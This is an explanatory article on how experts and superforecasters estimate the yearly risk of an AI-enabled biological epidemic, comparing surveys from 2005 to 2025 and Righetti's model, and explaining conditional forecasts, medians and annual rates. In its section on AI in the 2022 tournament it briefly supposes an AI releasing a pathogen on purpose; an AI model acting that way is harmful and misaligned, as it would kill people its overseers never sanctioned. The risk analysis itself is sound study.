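# Expert surveys and models of the yearly risk of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe

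## What the questions ask and how the answers are summarised

Since 2024, researchers have asked biosecurity specialists and skilled forecasters how likely people are to start a large epidemic in a given year, and how much artificial intelligence (AI) would raise that chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of a 2025 survey, the experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, with half the group above it and half below. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting virology experiments.

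Some specialists fear that large language models, the systems that run chatbots, will let many more people do dangerous biological work, because the models can explain laboratory protocols and help a user work out why an experiment failed. Past events are little help in judging how large that danger is. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, and no deliberate attack has yet caused an epidemic. So researchers ask people for probabilities, or build models that multiply several estimates together.

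Whether the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% can be read as the effect of AI depends on which event the respondents had in mind and how much AI progress they already assumed in the 0.3% estimate. How much the respondents disagreed also matters, and a median doesn't show it.

### The parts of a question

A forecasting question of this kind specifies an event, a death threshold, a cause and a period, and questions involving AI also include a condition. The 2025 survey asked about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute memo on the same survey, gives the condition as AI systems reaching the stated test results in the first quarter of 2026. That leaves about two years for would-be attackers to learn to use the new capability and for governments to respond to it.

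Small changes in wording can matter a lot. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, also asked about 2028, but they counted any human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so an expensive outbreak with few deaths would qualify. They included accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as intentional releases. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, but his death threshold is lower, at 10,000 within three years.

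Righetti's baseline estimate is 0.15% a year, half the figure from the 2025 survey, but the two are not directly comparable because they cover different events. Righetti uses a lower death threshold, which raises the probability, and excludes accidents, states and larger groups, which lowers it, and nobody has measured the size of either effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides a more extreme contrast. In its survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that some AI-driven event, biological or not, would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The death threshold is 2,000 times lower than in the epidemic surveys, and the period is more than twenty years long.

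### Three meanings of "baseline"

The baseline is the estimate before any AI condition comes in, and researchers use the word for at least three different things.

It can mean the risk in a world without AI. A laboratory trial can approximate that world on a small scale by using a control group. In the trial that Parry and colleagues asked about, one group of novices had the internet but no language models. No such control group exists for the yearly risk of an epidemic, so a respondent would have to imagine one.

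The baseline can also mean the risk with today's AI. Righetti uses this kind of baseline, starting from the roughly 89,000 people he estimates might be able to synthesise a known virus today. A comparison with it measures the risk added by further AI progress and excludes whatever chatbots have already added.

Or it can be an unconditional forecast, in which respondents simply state the risk for a future year and make no special assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the label "unconditionally" for the baseline in one of its charts. A forecast for 2028 of this kind already includes the AI that a respondent expects by 2028, weighted by how likely it seems. With E for the epidemic and C for the condition, the relation is:

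P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(E | not C)

The vertical bar means "given that". The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published notes in which one member uses this method to forecast a different outcome, a million deaths due to AI. This forecaster put the chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within ten years at about 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at about 70% if it arrives and 20% if it does not. The unconditional probability is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. By these same estimates, superintelligence multiplies the risk by 1.75 compared with the unconditional forecast and by 3.5 compared with a future without it.

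Suppose a respondent to the epidemic survey gave exactly the two median answers, 0.3% for the baseline risk and 1.5% for the risk if the AI condition is met, and thought the condition 10% likely. The formula then puts this person's risk without the condition at about 0.17%. The risk with the condition is nine times that, whereas the published medians differ by a factor of five. A respondent who gave these two answers could not coherently think the condition more than 20% likely, because the condition alone would then contribute more than 0.3%. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, so their baseline was probably close to a forecast without that capability.

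### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast is the probability that a respondent gives on the assumption that a stated condition holds. If AI passes the test, the forecast risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. Some of this rise may well be causal, since a respondent can reason that a chatbot with the skills of a good virologist would help an attacker past the failures that stop most amateurs. But the answer can also reflect what the same respondent infers from the pass, such as that AI in general is moving faster than expected, that specialised tools for designing biological molecules have improved too, and that more laboratories will be handling dangerous viruses by 2028. So a regulator who stopped one model from discussing virology could not count on bringing the risk back to 0.3%.

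McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) deliberately used this property in *Conditional Trees*. They asked eight superforecasters how their estimate of the risk of human extinction through AI would change if various indicator events happened or did not happen, and ranked the events by how informative they were. Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, was among the top five. Presumably the forecasters saw high revenue as a sign of how far the technology had come, not as a cause of extinction.

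A randomised trial gives stronger evidence of causation because access to AI is assigned at random, but its findings apply to the people in the trial and the tasks they did. Parry and colleagues again used conditional forecasts to link trial results to epidemics. They asked respondents to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with language models complete the core laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and the researchers reasonably describe the trial result as a "signal" of risk.

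Modellers instead choose which inputs AI changes and keep the others fixed. Righetti, for instance, raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%, but leaves unchanged the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. The resulting difference in risk is causal by construction, but it depends on his judgement about what else would change. He also doubles the share of graduates who would try in a given year, because he thinks better odds might attract more attempts. His AI scenario assumes that no new safeguards are introduced, so the result is conditional on that as well.

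### Percentage points, ratios, medians and means

The AI increment is the conditional forecast minus the baseline, in percentage points. In the 2025 survey, the risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increment of 1.2 points and a five-fold increase. In Righetti's model, it rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, which is a smaller increment (0.9 points) but a larger proportional increase (seven-fold).

The added expected harm depends on the percentage-point increase in risk. An extra 1.2 percentage points on the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, whereas a five-fold rise from one in a million would add less than one. Ratios are easier to carry over between questions with different death thresholds, provided that AI raises the chance of small and large outbreaks by about the same factor.

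Both measures are harder to interpret for a group, because the answers vary so widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median baseline was 0.3%, but the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

An example with five invented respondents shows how this affects the arithmetic. Their medians are set to match those of the 2025 survey, and everything else about them is made up.

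| Respondent | Baseline | Under the AI condition | Increment, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.001 | 2 |
| B | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 2 |
| C | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 5 |
| D | 1% | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| E | 10% | 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of the column | 2.27% | 3.72% | 1.45 | 2.5 |

The ratio of the two medians is five, but only C thinks that AI multiplies the risk by five, and the median of the individual ratios is two. The results are closer for increases in percentage points, where the medians differ by 1.2 points and the median individual increase is 1 point. McCaslin and colleagues warn in a footnote that calculating the change for each person and then averaging can lead to "quite a different story" from comparing group averages. The published medians of 0.3% and 1.5% therefore do not show whether a typical expert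 in the 2025 survey expected a five-fold rise.

The mean baseline in the table is 2.27%, more than seven times the median, and 88% of it comes from E alone. Answers in real surveys are skewed in the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 AI researchers who estimated that risk, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

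The best summary depends on its purpose. The median describes the middle of a group fairly well, and a single extreme answer has little effect on it. But someone who had to act, and who thought each of the five equally likely to be right, should use the mean, because the one-in-five chance that E is right already adds two percentage points to the estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is a compromise, and for the five baselines it is 0.17%. In the notes from Samotsvety, a forecaster who wavers between 0.2% and 20% on one question considers using the geometric mean, which would give 2%, while the ordinary mean would give 10.1%.

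### From several years to one

Some surveys ask about a period of several years, and comparison then requires an annual figure. If the risk is the same every year, call it r, the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − r)^n. That must equal 1 − P, where P is the probability for the whole period. Solving for r gives:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) derives annual rates from a forecasting tournament held in 2022. One question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, by the end of 2030. The median expert gave a probability of 1.22%. Over seven years the formula gives 1 − 0.9878^(1/7), or about 0.18% a year, which agrees with Clancy's figure. Dividing 1.22% by seven gives 0.17%, which is close enough, but division is inaccurate for large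 probabilities. The 62% for an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 works out at about 3.9% a year, while division gives 2.5%.

An annual rate calculated from a long-term forecast assumes that the risk is constant, so it can be a poor guide to a single year such as 2028. The tournament also had forecasts for 2050 and 2100, from which Clancy calculates separate rates for experts: 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% after that. The 2100 forecast of 10.25% alone gives a flat 0.14% a year, which hides the higher rate between 2030 and 2050.

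### Who answers

Subject-matter experts are people researchers choose for their knowledge of biology or biosecurity. For the 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 of them from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory work only. Someone who grows viruses in a laboratory knows how often the procedure fails, while a specialist in terrorism may have a better idea of how many people would ever attempt it. Parry and colleagues treated 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists as separate groups.

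Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, often on geopolitics. The name is partly a trademark. Seven of the eight in the study by McCaslin and colleagues had the official designation from the company Good Judgment, and the eighth had a comparable record. Superforecasters are used to estimating the probability of uncertain events, starting from how often similar events have happened, but they usually lack first-hand experience of laboratory work.

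Researchers ask both experts and superforecasters because neither group has all the relevant skills and their answers can differ a lot. On the tournament question about an engineered pathogen by 2030, the median superforecaster gave 0.25%, about a fifth of the experts' 1.22%. It is hard to tell which group deserves more trust, because superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions and events this rare offer almost no chance to score anyone's forecasts. Selection complicates the comparison further, since people who already fear a danger may be more likely to make a career of studying it. In McCaslin and colleagues' work on AI risk, all the experts were highly concerned and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the researchers could not separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of professional training or prior opinion.

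## Estimates made before language models: the surveys of 2005, 2008 and 2022

Researchers were asking for the odds of a deliberate or engineered epidemic well before chatbots existed. A US senator polled security specialists in 2005, and two Oxford philosophers summarised a questionnaire from a conference in 2008. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, from which Clancy derived annual rates, experts and superforecasters answered several such questions. Converted to annual rates, the median answers range from about one in 50 to about one in 800,000. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions, and a good part of the rest comes from differences between the people answering.

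### The 2005 survey and the two decades after it

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent his questions to 132 people in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. The participants listed in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) include many diplomats, former officials and scholars of arms control, among them the former senator Sam Nunn, the retired general Norman Schwarzkopf and the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Lugar invited people from the political left and right and several dozen from outside the United States, but nobody then serving in the administration. Most of the group seem to have known more about nuclear weapons than about microbes. Of the questionnaire's fourteen questions about threats, eight concerned nuclear threats and two concerned biological ones.

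In the biological questions, respondents estimated the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten. The survey did not define "major" or "numerous". The anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five people, so a respondent with those in mind might have counted an attack with fifty deaths. The event is narrower than the human-caused epidemics of the later surveys because it leaves out accidents and attacks by states, but broader because the disease doesn't have to spread from person to person.

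The median answer was 10% for five years and 20% for ten. The means were much higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because the answers were widely scattered. On the ten-year question, three people gave less than 4% and four gave 97% or more. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, noticed a cluster of answers between 50% and 59% on most of the survey's attack questions, and suspect that many respondents simply wrote 50%. On the ten-year biological question, about eleven of the 79 answers fell in that range, and they account for about seven points of the 32.6% mean. Some of those respondents may have meant little more than that they didn't know.

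A figure for the combined risk of an attack with any weapon of mass destruction (nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological) got more attention. Lugar wrote that this risk was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten, and CBS News reported the 50% as the experts' conclusion, although the survey had no question about the combined risk. Booker and colleagues could find no combination of the published means or medians that produces these values, but one simple calculation comes close. Multiplying the median chances of *no* attack over five years gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.52, and so a 48% chance of at least one attack. The same calculation for ten years gives 67%. It assumes that the four kinds of attack are independent, which Lugar himself warns against. If the risks tend to rise and fall together, the true combined figure is lower. The 50% is five times the median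 for a biological attack, so it is not a usable estimate of biological risk.

The survey's five-year period ended in 2010 and its ten-year period in 2015. No such biological attack happened in either period. Booker and colleagues, writing almost two decades after the survey, reported no attacks of any of the four kinds since 2005.

The absence of an attack does not by itself show that the experts were wrong, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen nine times out of ten. In December 2009 a writer at Arms Control Wonk, a blog on weapons policy, remarked that 2010 would have to be a very bad year for the five-year estimates to prove right. Booker and colleagues also judge the experts' predictions to be poor, but their own calculations support this less than they claim. They take the mean answer as the expected number of attacks and apply the Poisson distribution,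 a standard formula for counts of rare events, which gives a 72% chance of no biological attack within ten years. So even using the mean, which is well above the median, no attack was the most likely outcome. In one comparison they count as correct only respondents who answered exactly 0%, so anyone who gave a higher figure is counted as wrong unless the attack happens.

The decade without an attack counts heavily against the four people who answered 97% or more, since they had given that outcome at most a 3% chance. It barely separates the other respondents. Someone who answered 20% gave the actual outcome an 80% chance and someone who answered 1% gave it 99%, so the evidence favours the lower answer by a factor of only 1.24. The effect is also small when Booker and colleagues use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability on new evidence) to combine the survey's nuclear answers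 with the absence of attacks. The mean ten-year risk falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this purely as an illustration, because they distrust the survey as a starting point.

The four kinds of attack together provide slightly more evidence. Again assuming independence, the median forecasts imply about a 33% chance of a decade with none of them. The absence of any such attack is weak evidence that the forecasts were too high, and weaker still if the risks are linked.

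Lugar had warned that the study was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but most later writers left out the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey. Only 14 criticise it outright, and another 15 express some doubt but use the numbers anyway. Of the 94 that quote specific figures, 14 mention how widely the answers varied.

### Forecasts to the end of the century

The second survey covered much larger disasters over a much longer period. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Organisers gave participants an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians but not how many people answered.

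The median estimates were a 30% chance that the single biggest engineered pandemic would kill at least a million people, a 10% chance that it would kill at least a billion and a 2% chance that it would end humanity. For the biggest natural pandemic, the figures were 60%, 5% and 0.05%. The participants evidently thought a natural pandemic was more likely to kill a million people, but an engineered one was more likely to kill a billion or end humanity. "Engineered" describes the pathogen rather than how it gets out, so an accident with a modified virus would count, but it is unclear whether a deliberate release of ordinary smallpox would.

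Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a box blank because they thought the chance was zero, in which case excluding those answers would raise the medians. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a set of detailed scenarios a higher total probability than the same possibilities described in one phrase. Listing nanotechnology weapons, nanotechnology accidents, nuclear war and nuclear terrorism in separate rows encourages this bias. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also presumably more worried about them than most scientists.

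The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was far more careful than the earlier surveys. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from various fields. They made individual forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and then joined teams and tried to change each other's minds.

The main tournament included the question that Clancy used, about an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity (some 80 million people). Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median superforecaster gave a 4% probability of this happening by 2100, compared with 10.25% for the biorisk experts.

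The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, about 800 million today, and extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. They worried that discussing these outcomes would create an information hazard, meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread. The tournament rewarded persuasive explanations, and a persuasive explanation of how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might help someone build it. So participants answered these questions in separate short surveys before and after the tournament, and gave no written rationales. The two groups disagreed most on these questions, and there is no written record of their reasons.

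In the survey after the tournament, the biorisk experts' median for an engineered catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.8% for superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 1% and 0.01%. The two groups were much closer on natural pathogens, with a median for a catastrophe of 0.85% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

These expert medians come from only seven people. Of the 80 experts, 14 specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Seven of the 14 completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. In reply to a reader of Williams's post, they said they would expect their biorisk experts to be more concerned about extinction than people attending a conference on global health security.

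Discussion didn't bring the groups' estimates closer together either. Between the first survey and the last, the superforecasters' median for extinction through an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams reports that these shifts remain when the comparison includes only people who answered both times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that neither group changed the other's views much during the four months of the tournament as a whole.

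The written rationales for the other biological questions give some idea of where forecasters disagreed. For natural pandemics, they could start from the historical record, and teams most often put the yearly chance of one that kills over 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35%. For biological weapons, most counted only confirmed uses, which gave them a starting rate of zero on nearly every question, so they needed other reasons to estimate anything higher. The exception was use by states with at least 1,000 deaths, where they could cite Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. Most teams expected better technology to put dangerous pathogens within reach of more people, and some thought attack would become easier than defence. Others doubted that anyone could easily make a virus both lethal and contagious enough, or questioned why a state would want a weapon it couldn't aim.

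Some of the experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Asked how many times biological weapons would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the median expert answered zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. Superforecasters expected 0.15 and 0.038 such events, or 0.19 in total, even though they were less worried than the experts about an engineered catastrophe. Accidents don't explain the experts' greater worry, because they also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than the superforecasters did. Part of the explanation may be that the catastrophe forecasts run to 2100 and the attack forecasts only to 2050. Some experts may also have rounded a small expected number down to zero. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts may have had in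 mind a route the questions didn't cover.

### The annual rates, and why they differ

The table converts each median to a constant annual rate with the formula given earlier, using 92 years for the conference survey and 78 for the tournament.

| Source | Event | Period | Median | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar | Major biological terrorist attack, "numerous fatalities" | 5 years | 10% | 2.1% |
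| | The same | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Engineered pandemic, at least 1 million deaths | Before 2100 | 30% | 0.39% |
| | At least 1 billion deaths | Before 2100 | 10% | 0.11% |
| | Extinction | Before 2100 | 2% | 0.022% |
| Williams, biorisk experts | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | By 2100 | 10.25% | 0.14% |
| | At least 10% | By 2100 | 3% | 0.039% |
| | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% | 0.013% |
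| Williams, superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | By 2100 | 4% | 0.052% |
| | At least 10% | By 2100 | 0.8% | 0.010% |
| | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.01% | 0.00013% |

The superforecasters expected 0.19 attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050, which averages out to a rate of about 0.7% a year. That is higher than the conference's figure for a million deaths, as one would expect with a lower threshold.

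The highest rate in the table is about 17,000 times the lowest. Differences in the death threshold explain much of this gap, since each group's rates fall as the threshold rises. In the conference survey, the annual rate falls by a factor of 3.4 between a million deaths and a billion, and by another factor of five between a billion and extinction. Superforecasters' rates fall fivefold between 1% and 10% of humanity, and eightyfold between 10% and extinction. Lugar's "numerous fatalities" could mean a few dozen, so his survey would be at the top of the table even if respondents to all the surveys held the same views about biology.

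The tournament gives the clearest evidence of how the choice of respondents affects the estimates, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The choice mattered more for more extreme events. The experts' median was 2.6 times the superforecasters' for the death of 1% of humanity, almost four times for the death of 10%, and a hundred times for extinction. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 of the short-run questions and found the two groups about equally accurate, so their records so far don't settle which group to believe.

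One question from the 2008 conference and one from the 2022 tournament have nearly the same threshold and horizon. The conference asked about a billion deaths before 2100. The tournament asked about the death of 10% of humanity by 2100, which is if anything slightly easier to meet, apart from its five-year limit. Yet the conference's annual rate is three times that of the tournament's experts and eleven times that of its superforecasters. The difference must come from the sample, the date, or the way the organisers asked, but there is no way to tell how much each contributed. Fourteen years of new biotechnology might have raised the estimates, and the Covid-19 pandemic could have pushed them in either direction, since it showed both how fast a virus can spread and how fast laboratories can produce a vaccine.

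The effect of the horizon is harder to isolate. In Lugar's survey, doubling the period doubled the median estimate, so the annual rate barely changed. The other two surveys yield only averages over 78 or 92 years. Such averages can hide large changes in the annual rate, as Clancy's separate rates for the tournament's experts show. The date of Lugar's survey also matters, because he asked about the next few years when the attacks of September 2001 were still recent. His report refers to them repeatedly.

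### AI in the forecasts

None of the three exercises included a question about how the risk of an epidemic would change if AI reached a stated level. The conference survey listed AI as a separate danger, with a median estimate of 10% that superintelligent AI would kill at least a million people before 2100. A participant who feared that AI would help someone design a virus could have counted that risk under AI, under epidemics, or under both.

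In the tournament, too, AI and pathogens were separate subjects. The organisers asked for unconditional forecasts, which Williams calls "all-things-considered" estimates, so the numbers should already include the effect of any AI that forecasters expected. Williams suggests that the experts' odd pattern of answers may reflect routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. But a single unconditional number doesn't show how much of the risk a forecaster attributes to AI. Someone could arrive at the superforecasters' 4% by thinking that AI makes no difference, or by giving AI an even chance of becoming a capable biologist and thinking this would raise the risk from 1% to 7%.

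For the same reason, these surveys don't provide a baseline for a world without AI. Participants gave their last tournament forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but subtracting those forecasts from a later survey's estimates wouldn't isolate the effect of language models. The difference would also reflect any changes in threshold, horizon and sample, which alone can change an annual rate by far more than a factor of five. Williams counts the unconditional format as a limitation of the tournament. She proposes asking for estimates conditional on which policies governments adopt, and adding short-run questions on topics such as AI's progress in understanding biology.

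## The 2025 survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters

Williams later led a Forecasting Research Institute survey that addressed the main weakness she had found in the tournament by asking for conditional forecasts as well as an unconditional one. TIME, which saw the study before publication, reported that the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute published it in July 2025.

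By then AI had met the condition behind the 1.5% forecast, years earlier than most respondents expected. This allowed an unusually early check on how well they understood AI progress. It also made the 1.5% harder to interpret, because respondents gave that figure when they thought the condition was far off, and they might not stand by it now that AI has met it.

### The respondents

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 78% of the 46 experts had a doctorate. The most common field of study was some branch of biology (46%), followed by medicine (26%). The group was larger and more senior than the small group of biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament.

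Recruiting partly through biosecurity workshops and think tanks probably tilted the sample towards people already worried about the subject. The laboratory faculty may have offset this somewhat. None of the recruitment routes specifically targeted people who study terrorism, although the risk depends heavily on how many people would want to start an epidemic.

There were also 22 superforecasters, about half the number of experts, so their medians are less certain.

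Righetti, one of the Forecasting Research Institute report's thirteen authors, later used some of the survey answers as evidence for his own model, so the survey and the model are not fully independent. Another author, Seth Donoughe, is at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. TIME reports that he was testing AI systems on virology troubleshooting at the time of the survey and that the respondents did not know this. They therefore answered without any hint of the result, but at least one author may have had some idea of how close AI was to meeting the condition that became the headline.

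### The question and its baseline

The institute asked for "the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic" with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. TIME used the word "pandemic", which suggests something larger than the question required, because an epidemic of that size could stay within one region.

On a natural reading, the event covers laboratory accidents and attacks by states as well as terrorism, and Parry and colleagues explicitly counted accidents in the institute's later survey. AI's effect on the total risk depends on the mix of causes. A chatbot that coaches amateurs through laboratory work could make terrorism much more likely while barely changing the chance that a trained scientist becomes infected at work. Suppose a respondent attributed 0.05 of the 0.3 percentage points to terrorism and the rest to accidents and states. If AI affected only terrorism, the risk from terrorism would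 have to rise 25-fold for the total to reach 1.5%. If the respondent instead attributed the whole 0.3% to terrorism, a five-fold rise would be enough. The published medians are compatible with either view.

The baseline is an unconditional forecast, according to the label in the institute's chart, so respondents could account for new laws, new defences and the AI progress they expected. They could also include any help they thought chatbots already gave would-be attackers, since chatbots had been in wide use for two years when the survey began.

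The respondents estimated the risk for a specific year three years ahead. TIME describes the 0.3% as the risk "in any given year", which is a reasonable simplification if little changes from year to year.

### The capability scenarios

The institute wrote thirteen scenarios about what large language models could do, each describing a result on an evaluation, and its memo charts the experts' answers to six of them. This format is useful because AI companies already run biological tests on their models before release but, Righetti argues, have few ways of turning the results into estimates of risk. If experts have said in advance how much risk they would infer from a particular result, a company that gets that result has at least a rough idea of how worried to be.

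The scenarios cover quite different things. In the one based on the Virology Capabilities Test, respondents had to assume that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists, which is a higher standard than beating a typical individual virologist. In another, AI does well on questions about creating biological threats that require long written answers. In others, 10% or 50% of non-experts manage to synthesise live influenza virus with AI's help.

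A good score on a written test shows that a model can give the right advice, but not that an amateur would ask the right question, understand the answer and have the manual skill to act on it. The experts Righetti interviewed for his own report disagreed strongly about how much manual skill matters. Some pointed out that new students need months to carry out laboratory protocols even with a supervisor beside them. Others thought talent varies a lot and that some amateurs would learn quickly.

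The influenza scenarios avoid this problem by assuming that people succeed, but it is much harder to find out whether such a scenario has come true. Righetti's model uses a similar threshold, defined by a randomised trial in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza strain within three months. Such a trial takes much longer than a written test, which researchers can give a model as soon as it exists.

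The Forecasting Research Institute describes the timing of the test scenarios in two slightly different ways. In its memo, the institute writes that certain results "were achieved" in the first quarter of 2026, while in its newsletter post it describes what would happen if researchers performed the evaluation in that quarter. AI reaches the standard in early 2026 under the memo's wording but may have reached it earlier under the post's, which would give both attackers and governments more than two years to adapt.

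### The medians

These are the experts' medians that the institute gives in its summaries, with the changes worked out from them.

| Assumption | Median risk in 2028 | Increase, in points | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | – | – |
| AI matches the top virologist team on the VCT | 1.5% | 1.2 | 5 |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 0.1 | 1.3 |

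If the yearly risk stayed at 0.3%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3%. At 1.5%, it would be 14%.

Other scenarios besides the VCT also had a large effect. In the study's abstract, the Forecasting Research Institute links the 1.5% to "several hypothetical LLM capabilities", and its memo describes some of the other increases as similar in size.

The median for the VCT scenario is slightly higher than for the influenza scenario, which is odd because the influenza scenario seems more worrying. If half of all non-experts could make influenza, millions of people would have a dangerous skill that few have now. An AI that does well on a written test might help bring that about, but it might equally be of little use to anyone without laboratory training.

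Chance could account for a difference this small. With 46 answers, the median is the average of the 23rd and 24th, so 1.25% probably means that one of those two experts answered 1% and the other 1.5%. One different answer near the middle could have changed the median. Respondents may also have thought of influenza as only one virus, and taken success on the VCT as a sign that AI could help with many. Or they may have treated both scenarios as descriptions of a world in which AI is good at biology, and raised their estimate to between 1% and 2% without weighing the details. If so, the survey is better evidence of whether experts think capable AI would be dangerous than of which test result should cause concern.

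The confidence intervals in the institute's chart show how much the median might differ in another sample of similar experts, not how widely opinions varied. For 46 answers, a standard method that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution uses the 16th-lowest and 31st-lowest answers as the limits of a 95% interval. For 22 superforecasters, it uses the 6th and 17th, which are much nearer the ends of the range. When answers differ by factors of a hundred or more, as they often do on questions like this, even the 16th and 31st can be far apart. But the increase from the baseline to the conditional forecasts is better established than wide intervals would suggest, because the same people gave both, and someone who is unusually pessimistic about epidemics will tend to give a high answer to each.

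Superforecasters gave similar results, according to the institute. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were closer on engineered pathogens when the death threshold was lower. The 2025 survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths is far below any in those questions, which may explain part of the agreement. The broader sample of experts may also have contributed.

The agreement gives the estimates some support, because superforecasters have no professional stake in biosecurity and good reason to be careful with small probabilities. But it isn't independent confirmation, because neither group had an AI-assisted epidemic to learn from, and superforecasters who needed to know how hard it is to make a virus presumably relied on specialists' writing.

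### What respondents thought amateurs could do

The institute also asked about the steps that lead up to an attack, and Righetti published some of the answers in his own report. One set of questions was about how many of the people who set out to make a biological weapon would still be trying some months later. Another was about the chance that someone who worked for that long, in a proper laboratory and without police interference, would synthesise a virus. The second column of figures below is for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

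| Length of effort | Share who would persist that long | Chance of success for a science graduate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 35% | 0.8% |
| 6 months | about 15% | 3.5% |
| 12 months | about 5% | 7% |
| 24 months | about 1% | – |

Righetti combines the two columns into an overall success rate by multiplying the share of people who give up at each stage by their chance of having succeeded, then adding the results. In a rough version of the calculation, about 20% of would-be attackers last between three and six months (35% minus 15%), 10% last between six and twelve months, and 5% last more than a year. Using the success rate at the start of each period, the total is 0.2 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 3.5% + 0.05 × 7%, or 0.86%. Righetti's own figures are about 1% for science graduates and about 11% for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology.

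About four-fifths of the 0.86% comes from people who keep going for at least six months, though Righetti puts the share at 85%. Most beginners would have given up by then. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed up learning a great deal to make much difference, because ordinary beginners would have to finish within three to six months. The VCT measures the quality of advice rather than the speed of learning, and someone about to lose interest may need quick results more than expert answers.

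Respondents expected would-be attackers to be less persistent than past cases suggest. Among the bomb plots and biological crimes that Righetti reviewed, between 37% and 64% involved at least six months of planning, compared with the 15% in the survey. He suggests that the difficulty of making an epidemic weapon might discourage people. Past cases could also overstate persistence, since a plot dropped after a few weeks is unlikely to come to light.

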